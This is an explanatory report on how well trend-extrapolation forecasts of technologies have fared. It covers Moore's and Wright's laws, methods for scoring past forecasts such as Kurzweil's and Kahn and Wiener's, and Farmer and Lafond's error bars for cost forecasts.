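# The Track Record of Trend-Extrapolation Forecasts of Transformative Technologies

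## What a trend-extrapolation forecast claims

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity, or metric, by extending the curve that fits its past values. The metric may be the number of components on a computer chip, the price of a watt of solar capacity, the top speed of aircraft or the cost of reading a human genome. Many forecasters predict only how good or how cheap a technology will be in some future year. Others also use the metric to predict the date of an event, called a milestone, such as a moon landing or the arrival of human-level AI (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do). The method attracts most attention when the technology is transformative, meaning it would change how a whole economy or society works, because governments and firms may have to prepare for such a technology long before it exists.

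*Methods of Technological Forecasting* (Hetman, 1977), a survey for NATO's aerospace research advisers, describes trend extrapolation as fitting a mathematical curve to historical data and extending it forward. The method assumes that the factors behind past progress will continue to work much as before. Hetman said it was the most popular forecasting method, but noted that some people call it "naive" and considered its assumption highly controversial beyond a certain time horizon.

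### Where the practice came from

People have forecast technology for well over a century, but the American military made it a discipline. In September 1944 Henry H. Arnold, the commander of the US Army Air Forces, asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán to collect the most advanced aeronautical ideas of the war and project them into the decades after it. Von Kármán and 33 academic colleagues spent a year producing the fourteen volumes of *Toward New Horizons* (1945). *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn 1988), an official history, reports that the Air Force ran four more such studies by 1986, roughly one every ten years, each meant to forecast one to three decades ahead. The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* attributes this long horizon to the time it took to develop new weapons, which forced planners to estimate what an enemy would be capable of decades later.

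These early studies drew mainly on expert judgment. The RAND Corporation, which began in the late 1940s as a research organisation for the Air Force, tried to make this judgment more reliable with the Delphi method. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Extrapolation developed alongside Delphi as the way to forecast from data. Many private firms took up technology forecasting during the 1960s and 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010).

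*Technological Forecasting in Perspective* (1966) observed that government and industrial leaders were using the term "technological forecasting" more and more often but hardly agreed on what it meant. The following year, a military symposium in New Mexico brought together forecasters from RAND, the Navy, the aircraft maker Lockheed and the technology company TRW. In its proceedings, *Long Range Forecasting Methodology* (1967), RAND's Norman Dalkey conceded that nobody had yet established Delphi's place among the other techniques, including extrapolation. Researchers still study the trends themselves statistically, and *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford.

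### Exponential trends

Most of the forecasts in this report extend an exponential trend, which is growth or decline by a constant percentage per year. Suppose a machine performs 100 operations a second, and each year's model is about 41% faster than the last. The speeds in successive years are 100, 141, 200, 282 and 400. The speed doubles every two years, a period called its doubling time. After ten years it has doubled five times, to 3,200, and after twenty years it has doubled ten times, to 102,400. The speed increases more in the last two of those twenty years than in the first eighteen combined.

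On an ordinary graph, this curve stays near the bottom of the page and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to see whether the growth rate has changed. A logarithmic plot gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 51,200 to 102,400. The exponential trend becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and a lasting change in that rate, called a trend break, appears as a bend. But when the plot covers many powers of ten, a factor-of-two gap between forecast and outcome can look tiny.

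A trend may also be fitted with an S-curve or a hyperbolic curve instead of an exponential. An S-curve, usually a logistic curve, grows exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Early data may fit all three curves about equally well, which makes it hard to choose among them.

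### Moore's law and Wright's law

In the narrow sense, Moore's law is the regular doubling of components on a chip, which Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, first forecast in 1965. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* reports that even this narrow law's doubling time has changed, from one year at first to eighteen months and then two years. Over twenty years, a quantity grows by a factor of about a thousand if it doubles every two years, about ten thousand if it doubles every eighteen months, and about a million if it doubles every year.

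Nothing in the mathematics is peculiar to chips, and researchers often call any exponential trend in technology a generalized Moore's law, as *Anticipating the Next Technology* (2021) notes. In this general sense the law covers any cost that falls exponentially with time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it as

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

where p(t) is the cost in year t, p(0) is the cost at the start, e is the constant 2.718, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the cost is falling. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln p(t) = ln p(0) + μt, the straight line of the logarithmic plot. The cost halves every 0.693/|μ| years.

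Wright's law goes back to Theodore Wright's study of aeroplane manufacture in 1936. It replaces the calendar with experience: cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles. If z is cumulative production, then

p = B × z^ω

where B is a constant and ω is a negative exponent. Each doubling of z multiplies the cost by 2^ω. The common explanation is learning by doing, in that people who have made more of a thing know better how to make it.

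The two laws look like rival theories of progress. If Moore's law is literally true, costs fall with the passing of time, whatever anyone does. If Wright's law is true, costs stop falling when the factories stop. Yet the two usually give nearly the same forecast, for a reason that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative production itself grows exponentially at a rate r, so that z(t) = z(0) × e^(rt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

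p(t) = B × z(0)^ω × e^(ωrt)

The first two factors do not change with time. What remains is Moore's law, with μ = ωr.

This relationship can hold closely, as it does for solar panels. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) measured a μ of −0.121 for the price of solar modules and an r of 0.318 for their cumulative production. Dividing μ by r gives an exponent of −0.38, the same as a direct estimate of ω from the data. Cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years and each doubling cut the price by about 23%, which is equivalent to a fall of about 11% a year. The match is looser where production grew unevenly. For wind turbines, division gives −0.11 and direct estimation gives −0.07.

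All this depends on production growing exponentially, which it mostly does. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, and found roughly exponential growth in cumulative production in almost every case, though the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. Cumulative production is also steadier than annual production, because a bad year can halve a factory's output for that year but barely change the total it has ever made.

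Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production fell by half, to 0.159, and Wright's exponent stayed the same, the price would fall by about 6% a year and reach 55% of its starting level after ten years. Extending the old price trend would give 30%. Lafond and colleagues therefore consider Moore's law more convenient for business-as-usual forecasts, and Wright's law useful for estimating the effect of a policy, such as a subsidy that speeds up production. Using Wright's law this way requires that experience lowers cost, but some of the correlation may exist because lower prices make people buy more.

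### Four claims in one forecast

Either law yields, at most, a future value of a metric. Public forecasts of transformative technologies usually promise more than that, and the additions can go unnoticed. Hetman reproduced a complaint that forecasters let anticipations about science, engineering, economics and social impact become "loosely and thoughtlessly intermingled". The remedy, which he adapted from a book edited by James R. Bright, was a scale of seven levels that a forecast may address. It runs from new scientific knowledge through laboratory demonstration, prototype, first commercial use and wide adoption to social consequences, with a last level for future conditions that will themselves call for new technology. For forecasts that start from a trend, a shorter division into four claims will do:

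1. The metric keeps its trend.
2. The drivers of the trend, such as investment, demand or a supply of engineering ideas, continue.
3. A given level of the metric suffices for the milestone.
4. Effects on society follow from the milestone.

In an invented example, turning a cubic metre of seawater into fresh water costs $2 in 2000, and the cost has been halving every ten years as filter membranes improve. A forecaster predicts a cost of 50 cents in 2020. The forecaster argues that at that price, farmers in dry countries will grow wheat on desalinated water, and those countries will stop importing grain.

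In 2020 the cost is exactly 50 cents, and membranes have kept improving, as the forecaster expected. But nobody irrigates wheat this way, because pumping the water from the coast to the fields costs another dollar. The first claim was right and the third was wrong, because the milestone depended on two costs and the forecaster had a trend for only one of them. The forecast counts as a success if it is scored by the price of water, but as a failure if it is scored by whether farmers irrigate wheat with it.

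How much damage an error in the third claim does depends on its kind. If the forecaster has the right metric but the wrong level, the milestone is merely late, and for a cost that keeps to its trend the delay is easy to work out:

delay = halving time × log₂(error factor)

If pumping had cost nothing and farmers had needed water at 25 cents instead of 50, the error factor would have been 2 and the delay ten years. If they had needed it at 5 cents, the factor would have been 10 and the delay 33 years. With a cost that halves every year, the same tenfold error would have delayed the milestone by only a little over three years. An error in the required cost therefore matters less when the trend is fast, provided that it stays fast. But no trend can make up for a requirement that the forecast leaves out. If pumping alone costs more than a wheat farmer can pay, even free desalination would not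 bring the milestone about.

The second claim supplies the reason to believe the first. The National Research Council points out that extrapolation becomes harder if the driving forces change substantially, and Hetman advised analysts to "get behind the trend" and identify the factors that had produced it. A metric can also stay on its line after its original driver has failed. For example, membranes might have stopped improving in 2010 while a run of cheap electricity kept the price on its line. The price forecast for 2020 would still count as correct, but it would be a poor reason to trust the same line to 2040.

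The fourth claim has all the weaknesses of the others. Suppose the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the price trend holds, a 50% chance that farmers grow the wheat if it does, and a 50% chance that grain imports end if they grow it. The chance that imports end by this route is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. A reader who finds the price curve convincing has checked only the most likely of the three steps. Bright's levels are useful here too, because "farmers will grow wheat on desalinated water" could mean one trial field or a national industry, which may be decades apart.

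### Questions for judging a forecast

Someone deciding how far to trust such a forecast can work in steps. The last few steps apply to forecasts about AI.

1. How have earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out, under scoring rules that do not bend to fit the outcome?
2. How did the forecaster fit the trend, and how wide are the error bars? A hindcast, in which the method forecasts from data up to some past date and the analyst then scores it on what followed, is the usual test.
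3. Do the data favour an exponential over an S-curve or a hyperbola, or do they leave the choice open?
4. Is the metric the right one? Nagy and colleagues remark that no single number captures a technology's performance; a computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price.
5. What has been driving the trend, and would it respond to a change in production or policy?
6. Who will go on paying for it, and how far away are the physical limits?
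7. When the metric improves, do the results that people actually want improve with it?
8. If the milestone is human-level AI, how much computing power does the forecaster think it requires, and on what grounds?
9. Can the supply of chips, electricity, data and money support continued growth in the computing power that goes into training AI systems?
10. If the forecaster extrapolates the abilities of AI systems directly, does success on the test tasks carry over to ordinary work?
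11. How much confidence is left after all this, and in which of the four claims?

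## How to score old forecasts, and what the scores show

People usually quote a forecaster's record as the percentage of sampled forecasts that came true. To calculate it, a scorer must decide which forecasts to count, what each one means, how late an event can happen and still count, how hard it was to foresee, and who does the grading. These decisions can change the result substantially. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil scored his own forecasts for 2009, from one of his books, at 86%, while two groups of volunteers scored forecasts from the same book at 42% and 30%.

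### A procedure for scoring

The scorer should choose the sample before looking at any outcomes. People remember and repeat the forecasts that came true, so famous forecasts include too many hits. Critics can bias a sample in the other direction. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 that looked wrong, and Kurzweil objected, reasonably, that he had made 108. Grading every forecast in a document, or a random sample of them, avoids both problems.

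Forecasts can also drop out of a sample later, when graders can't establish what happened. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) graded forecasts from 17 documents that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had picked for their rigour and relevance, 16 of which contained original forecasts. These yielded 761 gradable forecasts looking ten or more years ahead, but Mullins's team could establish the outcome of only 435. An invention that appeared leaves more records than one that never did, so the missing forecasts may have failed more often than those with known outcomes.

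Next, the scorer turns each forecast into a checkable claim and writes down that reading before researching the outcome. Vague wording makes this hard. In 1964 a RAND panel forecast that by 1984 the military would be using a lightweight rocket weapon that one person could carry, even though the bazooka, which fits that description, had been in service since 1942. Mullins's graders assumed that they had misread the forecast, but a more lenient grader could as easily have marked it correct. The team used a written lexicon of ambiguous terms to keep such readings consistent.

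Scorers also need to set the tolerance on dates in advance. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 counted as right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones, and Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the longer forecasts did as well only because they were allowed larger errors. The window was 18 years for a thirty-year forecast and six for a ten-year one.

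A score also needs a baseline, because anyone can build a good record by forecasting obvious things, such as that taxes will still exist. The ideal baseline is what informed people expected at the time, but hardly anyone recorded it. Scorers therefore tend to rely on their own sense of what was obvious, which hindsight distorts because a correct forecast describes the world they now live in. Evidence from the period is more reliable. For example, Kurzweil's admirers credit him with foreseeing the public internet in a 1990 book. John Rennie replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) that the French had been booking train tickets and chatting with strangers through the Minitel network for years, on nearly three million terminals by 1987. But the newspaper article that supplied the French figure also supports Kurzweil a little, because it reported that the dream of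 an online society had so far come to nothing in the United States, so its success there was still in doubt.

Finally, several people should grade each forecast without seeing one another's grades. Their disagreements show which forecasts are too vague to score. The graders can also be tested for leniency by giving half of them a forecast and the other half its opposite. If 60% of the first group agree that a technology is widespread and 60% of the second agree that it is not, the graders tend to accept whatever they read.

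### What the large scorings found

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they called very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each forecast. A grade of 1 meant a remarkable forecast that had come true, 2 a good forecast that had come true, 3 "not yet", and 4 and 5 two degrees of wrong. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

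About 45% of the forecasts passed. The figure was about 80% in computers and communications and below 50% in the other fields. The panel's top-ranked forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and television broadcasts direct from satellites to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining ranked near the bottom. The pass mark was fairly strict. If six judges gave a forecast a 2 and the other two gave it a 3, it averaged 2.25 and failed, although three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true.

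In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) found it hard to tell how good a score of 45% is. Nobody had polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, and many of the entries were ambiguous. But he could compare the score with Kahn and Wiener's stated confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, which implies that they considered everything on the first list more than 83% likely. On this reading, a score of 45% means they were hugely overconfident.

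The Brier score measures the cost of such overconfidence. It averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their score is

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Someone who knew nothing about technology and gave each innovation a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

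Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, examined forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. As in Albright's results, accuracy varied by subject. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did significantly better than forecasts about physical effects. Neither collection consists of trend extrapolations, but in both, forecasters did best where performance had been improving exponentially for decades. A steady trend probably makes a field easier to forecast, even for people who never plot it. The forecasts about computing may also simply have been safer.

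Of these scorings, only Mullins's sets extrapolation beside expert opinion. The table leaves out two categories with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Right | Share | Main origin of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | UN population projections, a NASA study, a UN study of agriculture |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | Another NASA study |
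| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | Five reports, mostly on the world economy and resources |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | Four reports, including *The Year 2000* |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | The RAND panel of 1964 |

Extrapolation scored highest and expert opinion lowest. If the two methods were equally good and the forecasts independent, a gap this wide would arise by chance about once in ten thousand tries. Extrapolation also did significantly better than scenarios, but its lead over models and qualitative trend analysis was not significant.

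But the forecasts were not independent. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts come from one RAND study, and half of the extrapolations come from one UN publication on urban and rural population. Forecasts from the same document share assumptions and tend to succeed or fail together, so the comparison depends more on a handful of documents than on 141 separate forecasts. Among the extrapolations, 68% of those in the NASA study were right, compared with 20% in the agriculture study, a wider gap than between extrapolation and expert opinion. Without the NASA study, the success rate for extrapolation falls to 37% (19 of 52), about the same as for models.

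The extrapolations and expert forecasts also cover different subjects. A growing population will probably reach any nearby figure eventually, but a new invention may never arrive. Mullins could date the event in 52 of the extrapolations and only 19 of the expert forecasts. Of those, 38 extrapolations (73%) and 10 expert forecasts (53%) fell inside the permitted window. Most of extrapolation's lead therefore comes from events that never happened, and the RAND panel had chosen to forecast riskier events.

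Mullins also compared each method with random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time, assuming every event happens within 59 years. Mullins reports that all the methods beat guessing, but the statistical test could only detect a method that was worse than guessing, so passing it does not show that a method was better. With outliers removed, expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, less often than guessing would. However, 21% is too high a benchmark for the RAND panel, because a forecast of something that never happens is wrong whatever date it gives. If only a third of the events occurred, random dates would have succeeded about 7% of the time, and the panel did better than that.

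The evidence favours extrapolation over expert opinion, but only weakly. An earlier study by the same firm, limited to technology, also found that quantitative methods did best, which makes the ranking somewhat more credible. A cleaner comparison would have experts and trend-fitters forecast the same quantities at the same time. The next section covers statistical hindcasts, which come closer to a controlled test of extrapolation.

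### Kurzweil's score as a worked example

Kurzweil derives his forecasts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the capacity and price-performance of information technologies grow exponentially, even through wars and recessions. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains his forecasts for 2009, 2019 and later dates. Few forecasters have given outsiders so much to grade. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the book as one of its five case studies.

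In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 forecasts for 2009. He judged 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and combined the first two groups to get 86%. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, worked separately and gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and half of the ratings were plain "false". The lowest score comes from a grader who used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's forecasts, gave no credit for near misses and judged 4 of 59 correct.

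| Grader | Target year | Items | Right or nearly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% |
| Strict grader, Wikipedia's list | Mostly 2009 and 2019 | 59 | 7% |

The rows for volunteers give the share of ratings that were true or weakly true. The 7% and Kurzweil's 86% are scores for different sets of forecasts, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show stricter grading. More than half of Wikipedia's list, which scored 7%, concerned 2019, and the volunteers' grades for that year were also much lower. The first four rows cover the same forecasts from one book, but the graders disagreed on how many there were.

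That count can change a forecaster's score substantially. Kurzweil forecast that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true. The pair scores 50% if the statements are counted separately and zero if they are counted as a single forecast. With separate counting, a forecaster who adds "but most places will not have it yet" to every bold claim can be wrong about every new technology and still score 50%.

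For other forecasts, the dispute is about dates. Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 supercomputers would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity. The IBM machine he cited in 2010 performed a little over one quadrillion. He graded the forecast "essentially correct" because IBM was building a 20-quadrillion machine due in 2012, and because his book had given dates by decade. The forecast would also pass under Mullins's rule, which allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years. A grader who holds it to 2009 must fail it, since the machine he cited was nearly twenty times too slow. Three years is a defensible allowance, but Kurzweil granted it when he already knew how late the faster machine would be.

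Another score depends on the meaning of "commonly." Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be commonly used by 2009. He marked this correct because makers of image sensors and tiny mechanical devices already stacked their chips. IEEE Spectrum cited a 2008 market survey, which projected that even in 2015 such chips would make up only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest. Kurzweil is right if "commonly used" means that a buyer could find such a chip, but wrong if it means that an ordinary computer contained one. The difference would have mattered to someone deciding in 1999 whether to build a chip factory.

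Some forecasts are worded too clearly to leave room for interpretation. Kurzweil forecast that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. He called this "partially correct" because a dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009, though he conceded that dictation did not account for the majority of text. The forecast is false as written, since it was about how widely people would use dictation, and he gave himself partial credit because the technology existed.

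Kurzweil did better with a forecast that came almost straight from a trend line. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to perform about a trillion calculations a second by 2009. That year, a buyer could build a machine for about that price with a graphics card whose peak speed was 0.9 trillion. A graphics card's peak speed is arguably a poor measure of what a computer can do, but as a ten-year extrapolation of that number the forecast was close. The supercomputer forecast was about three years late. By contrast, the five statements about 2019 that all the volunteers called false were predictions about virtual reality, including a sense of touch so convincing that many people would prefer simulated encounters to real ones.

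Kurzweil was often right that computing power would keep growing on trend and often wrong about what would follow from it. A single accuracy percentage for the whole book combines both kinds of forecast, and far more of them are about how computers would be used than about how fast they would be. The percentage is therefore more useful for judging how far to trust his account of life with that much computing power than for judging how well he extrapolates computing power.

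The percentage also gives easy and hard forecasts equal weight. The volunteers rated the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue as the most accurate of the statements about 2019. Armstrong defended it as less trivial than it looks, because some people in 1999 expected a utopia. But the prediction doesn't depend on the law of accelerating returns, and a pessimist with no interest in computers could have made it.

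### How bad is the record?

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, assessed past forecasts in a 2022 essay, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. He placed Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", as someone whose forecasts were too aggressive overall but included some notable hits. He also used a new scoring of forecasts by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who came out better than Kurzweil. Most of these forecasters had made their predictions casually, without probabilities or much stated reasoning. Karnofsky argued that analysts who now spend thousands of hours on a forecast and train themselves to judge their own certainty should do better.

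This verdict depends partly on how Karnofsky counted. The scoring of the three writers had a middle category for ambiguous forecasts and near misses, which he left out. A writer with 40 clear hits, 30 forecasts in the middle category and 30 clear misses is right 57% of the time if the middle category is left out, but 40% of the time if it counts as misses. Leaving out forecasts that nobody can interpret is reasonable, but graders understood the near misses and found them wrong.

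Kurzweil's results for 2019 are open to a similar dispute. About 12% of the volunteers' ratings were "true" and 50% were "false", a ratio of roughly one to four. But when the ratings for each statement are averaged and rounded to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 statements are true and 32 are false, roughly one to eleven. Averaging pulls disputed statements towards the middle, so neither 3% nor 12% is the correct share of true predictions. The comparison shows that the volunteers agreed about Kurzweil's failures far more often than about his successes.

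Muehlhauser's point about baselines weakens both Karnofsky's verdict of "fine" and any claim that the record is terrible. We can't tell whether 45% over 33 years is an achievement without knowing what other informed people expected. Armstrong considered even the Youtopia volunteers' 30% much better than chance, because a specific forecast can fail in more ways than it can succeed. That is plausible, but he acknowledged that there is no decent way to establish a base rate for such varied and ambiguous forecasts.

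The evidence of overconfidence is firmer, because it requires only the forecasters' own statements. Kahn and Wiener appear to have expected about twice as many successes as they got, and Kurzweil's grades for himself were at least double the volunteers' grades. Stating probabilities, as Karnofsky recommends, makes overconfidence easier to measure but does not make a forecast accurate. A probability that depends mainly on one guessed input, such as the future price of computing, is no better than the guess. The long-range forecasts Karnofsky had in mind are also too recent to score.

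For now, readers can use the older results to make a rough correction. When a futurist like Kahn calls something very likely within a few decades, the record supports something closer to an even chance. When an extrapolation gives a date twenty years away, Mullins's figures suggest about an even chance that the event will happen 14 to 26 years after the forecast. The chance is probably lower for forecasts about inventions than for forecasts about population size.

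## How to fit a trend and put error bars on it

A forecast that a cost will fall a hundredfold in ten years is hard to use without some idea of how far off it could be. Farmer and Lafond derived error bars for such forecasts and checked them against the histories of 53 technologies. Their method requires only yearly costs adjusted for inflation, so a reader with the same data can apply it to someone else's forecast.

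### Starting from the latest cost

The traditional way to extrapolate is a regression, which fits Moore's law to past costs as a straight line on a logarithmic plot. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, the formula is

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

where μ is again the yearly rate of change and e(t) is the deviation from the line in year t. A forecaster who uses it treats every deviation as temporary. A shortage may push this year's cost above the line, but next year's cost will land somewhere around the same line as if the shortage had never happened.

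Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In the random walk model, each year's log cost is last year's log cost plus the usual change μ (the drift) and a random shock n(t). The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, the volatility. After a shock, the cost has no tendency to return to its earlier trend line. Suppose a component has been getting 10% cheaper every year and should cost $100 this year, but a shortage raises it to $130. The forecast for next year is a little over $90 with the regression and $117 with the random walk.

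The random walk is more plausible for technology because many of the things that change its costs, such as a better manufacturing process, have lasting effects. Farmer and Lafond report that it also forecasts better on average, especially a few years ahead. They relied on forecasting performance because the standard statistical tests for choosing between the two models require longer histories than most technologies have.

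Nagy and colleagues had used regression lines, which can make a forecast jump away from the latest data. Their solar data ended in 2009, after several years of rising costs, so the forecast for the next year dropped abruptly to the fitted line. Solar costs did then fall steeply, and the forecast did well. Across the whole set of technologies, though, their short-term forecasts were less accurate than those from the random walk.

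The regression also produces error bars that are too narrow. If all deviations from the trend are temporary and the forecaster has estimated the slope well, a twenty-year forecast is almost as certain as a one-year forecast. In a random walk, the shocks add up, so the uncertainty keeps growing even for a forecaster who knows the slope exactly.

To fit the random walk, a forecaster takes the logarithm of each cost and works out the change from each year to the next. The average change is the estimate of μ, and the standard deviation of the changes is the estimate of K. When the changes are averaged, all the costs in between cancel out, leaving

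estimated μ = (last log cost − first log cost) / m

where m is the number of yearly changes. An unusual cost in the first or last year therefore shifts the whole forecast, and anyone who chooses the starting year is partly choosing the trend. It is worth recalculating a published forecast from a few different starting years.

### How wide the error bars should be

The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest log cost plus τ times the estimated drift. Future shocks are one source of error. Each year's shock has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add, so τ years of shocks contribute K²τ to the variance of the forecast error.

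The other source is the estimated drift. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. A mistake in the drift is repeated every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large, and its variance is τ² times as large, which gives K²τ²/m. This mistake comes from past shocks and the rest of the error comes from future ones. The two are therefore independent, and the variances add again:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

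The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. At shorter horizons, most of the error comes from future shocks and grows roughly with the square root of time, while at longer horizons most of it comes from error in the estimated drift and grows roughly in proportion to time. A forecast forty years ahead based on ten yearly changes has a variance of K²(40 + 160), so 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the drift.

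Transistors make a good example. In Farmer and Lafond's data their cost has a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24, estimated from 38 years of costs, or 37 yearly changes. Over ten years the drift adds up to −5.0, and e^5 is about 148, so the projected fall is 148-fold. The standard deviation of the error in logs is

0.24 × √(10 + 100/37) = 0.86

which is a factor of about 2.4. The chance is roughly two in three that the fall will be between 63-fold and 350-fold. With only five yearly changes, and the same drift and volatility, the standard deviation is 0.24 × √(10 + 100/5) = 1.31. That is a factor of about 3.7, and the range widens to between 40-fold and 550-fold.

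This still understates the uncertainty of the forecast from five changes, because five are too few to measure K reliably. Farmer and Lafond therefore replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability. This multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises it by 6% for 37 changes and doubles it for five. The 95% interval then runs from about 26-fold to 840-fold with 37 changes, and from about 4-fold to 5,700-fold with five.

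The same calculation gives very different results for other products. The figures in the table use Farmer and Lafond's estimates and the simple formula, without the small-sample correction.

| Product | Drift | K | Yearly changes | Projected ten-year fall | One standard deviation, as a factor | The same error, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 148-fold | 2.4 | 1.7 |
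| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 36 | 90-fold | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| PVC plastic | −0.07 | 0.06 | 22 | 2.0-fold | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 39 | 1.2-fold | 1.3 | 14 |

The last column divides the error in logs by the drift to give the error in years, which matters most to someone forecasting a date. For transistors, an error of a factor of 2.4 amounts to less than two years of progress. For aluminium, a much smaller error amounts to 14 years. That error is also larger than the projected fall, so aluminium has about a one in four chance of costing more after ten years than it did at the start.

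Faster progress tends to be more erratic. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate at which costs fell, and this line accounts for 87% of the variation in K. For a cost falling as fast as that of transistors, the line gives a K of 0.40. The actual K for transistors was lower, so their progress was unusually steady for its speed. If a forecaster has only a few years of data on a fast-improving technology and finds a K far below the line, those years were probably unusually quiet.

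### Testing the formula on the past

In their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond took each past year, estimated the drift and volatility from the five preceding changes, and forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data. Using only five changes makes the forecasts less accurate but allows many more of them. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and the main tests used the 6,391 that extended no more than 20 years ahead. To pool errors from products as different as beer and transistors, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the volatility estimated for that forecast.

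These 6,391 forecasts provide much less evidence than 6,391 independent trials would, because forecasts made in 1980 and 1981 for the same technology share most of their data. The paper therefore used simulation to estimate how much the results varied by chance. It repeatedly generated artificial cost histories with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, and made the same forecasts from them.

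The real errors grew with the horizon at about the rate that the formula predicts. But the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, which means that the simple error bars are too narrow by a factor of about 1.4 in logs. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation: a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so the shocks partly reinforce one another instead of cancelling out. In their extended model, a fraction θ of each year's surprise carries over into the next year. For long histories and distant horizons, this multiplies the variance by about

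(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

A θ of 0.63 matched the errors best, which makes the multiplier 1.9. For the ten-year transistor forecast based on 37 changes, the full formula raises one standard deviation from a factor of 2.4 to 3.2.

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. It is still some evidence, because one value fitted all twenty horizons and the pooled errors then had the predicted distribution. When they instead estimated θ from each cost history and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, and their tests rejected that value as an explanation of the errors. Perhaps the higher figure also absorbs the effect of trend breaks, which occur in the data but are not in the model. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. A forecaster can use the wider error bars anyway, since past forecasts missed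 by that much. Accounting for the carry-over improved the central forecast by only a few percent.

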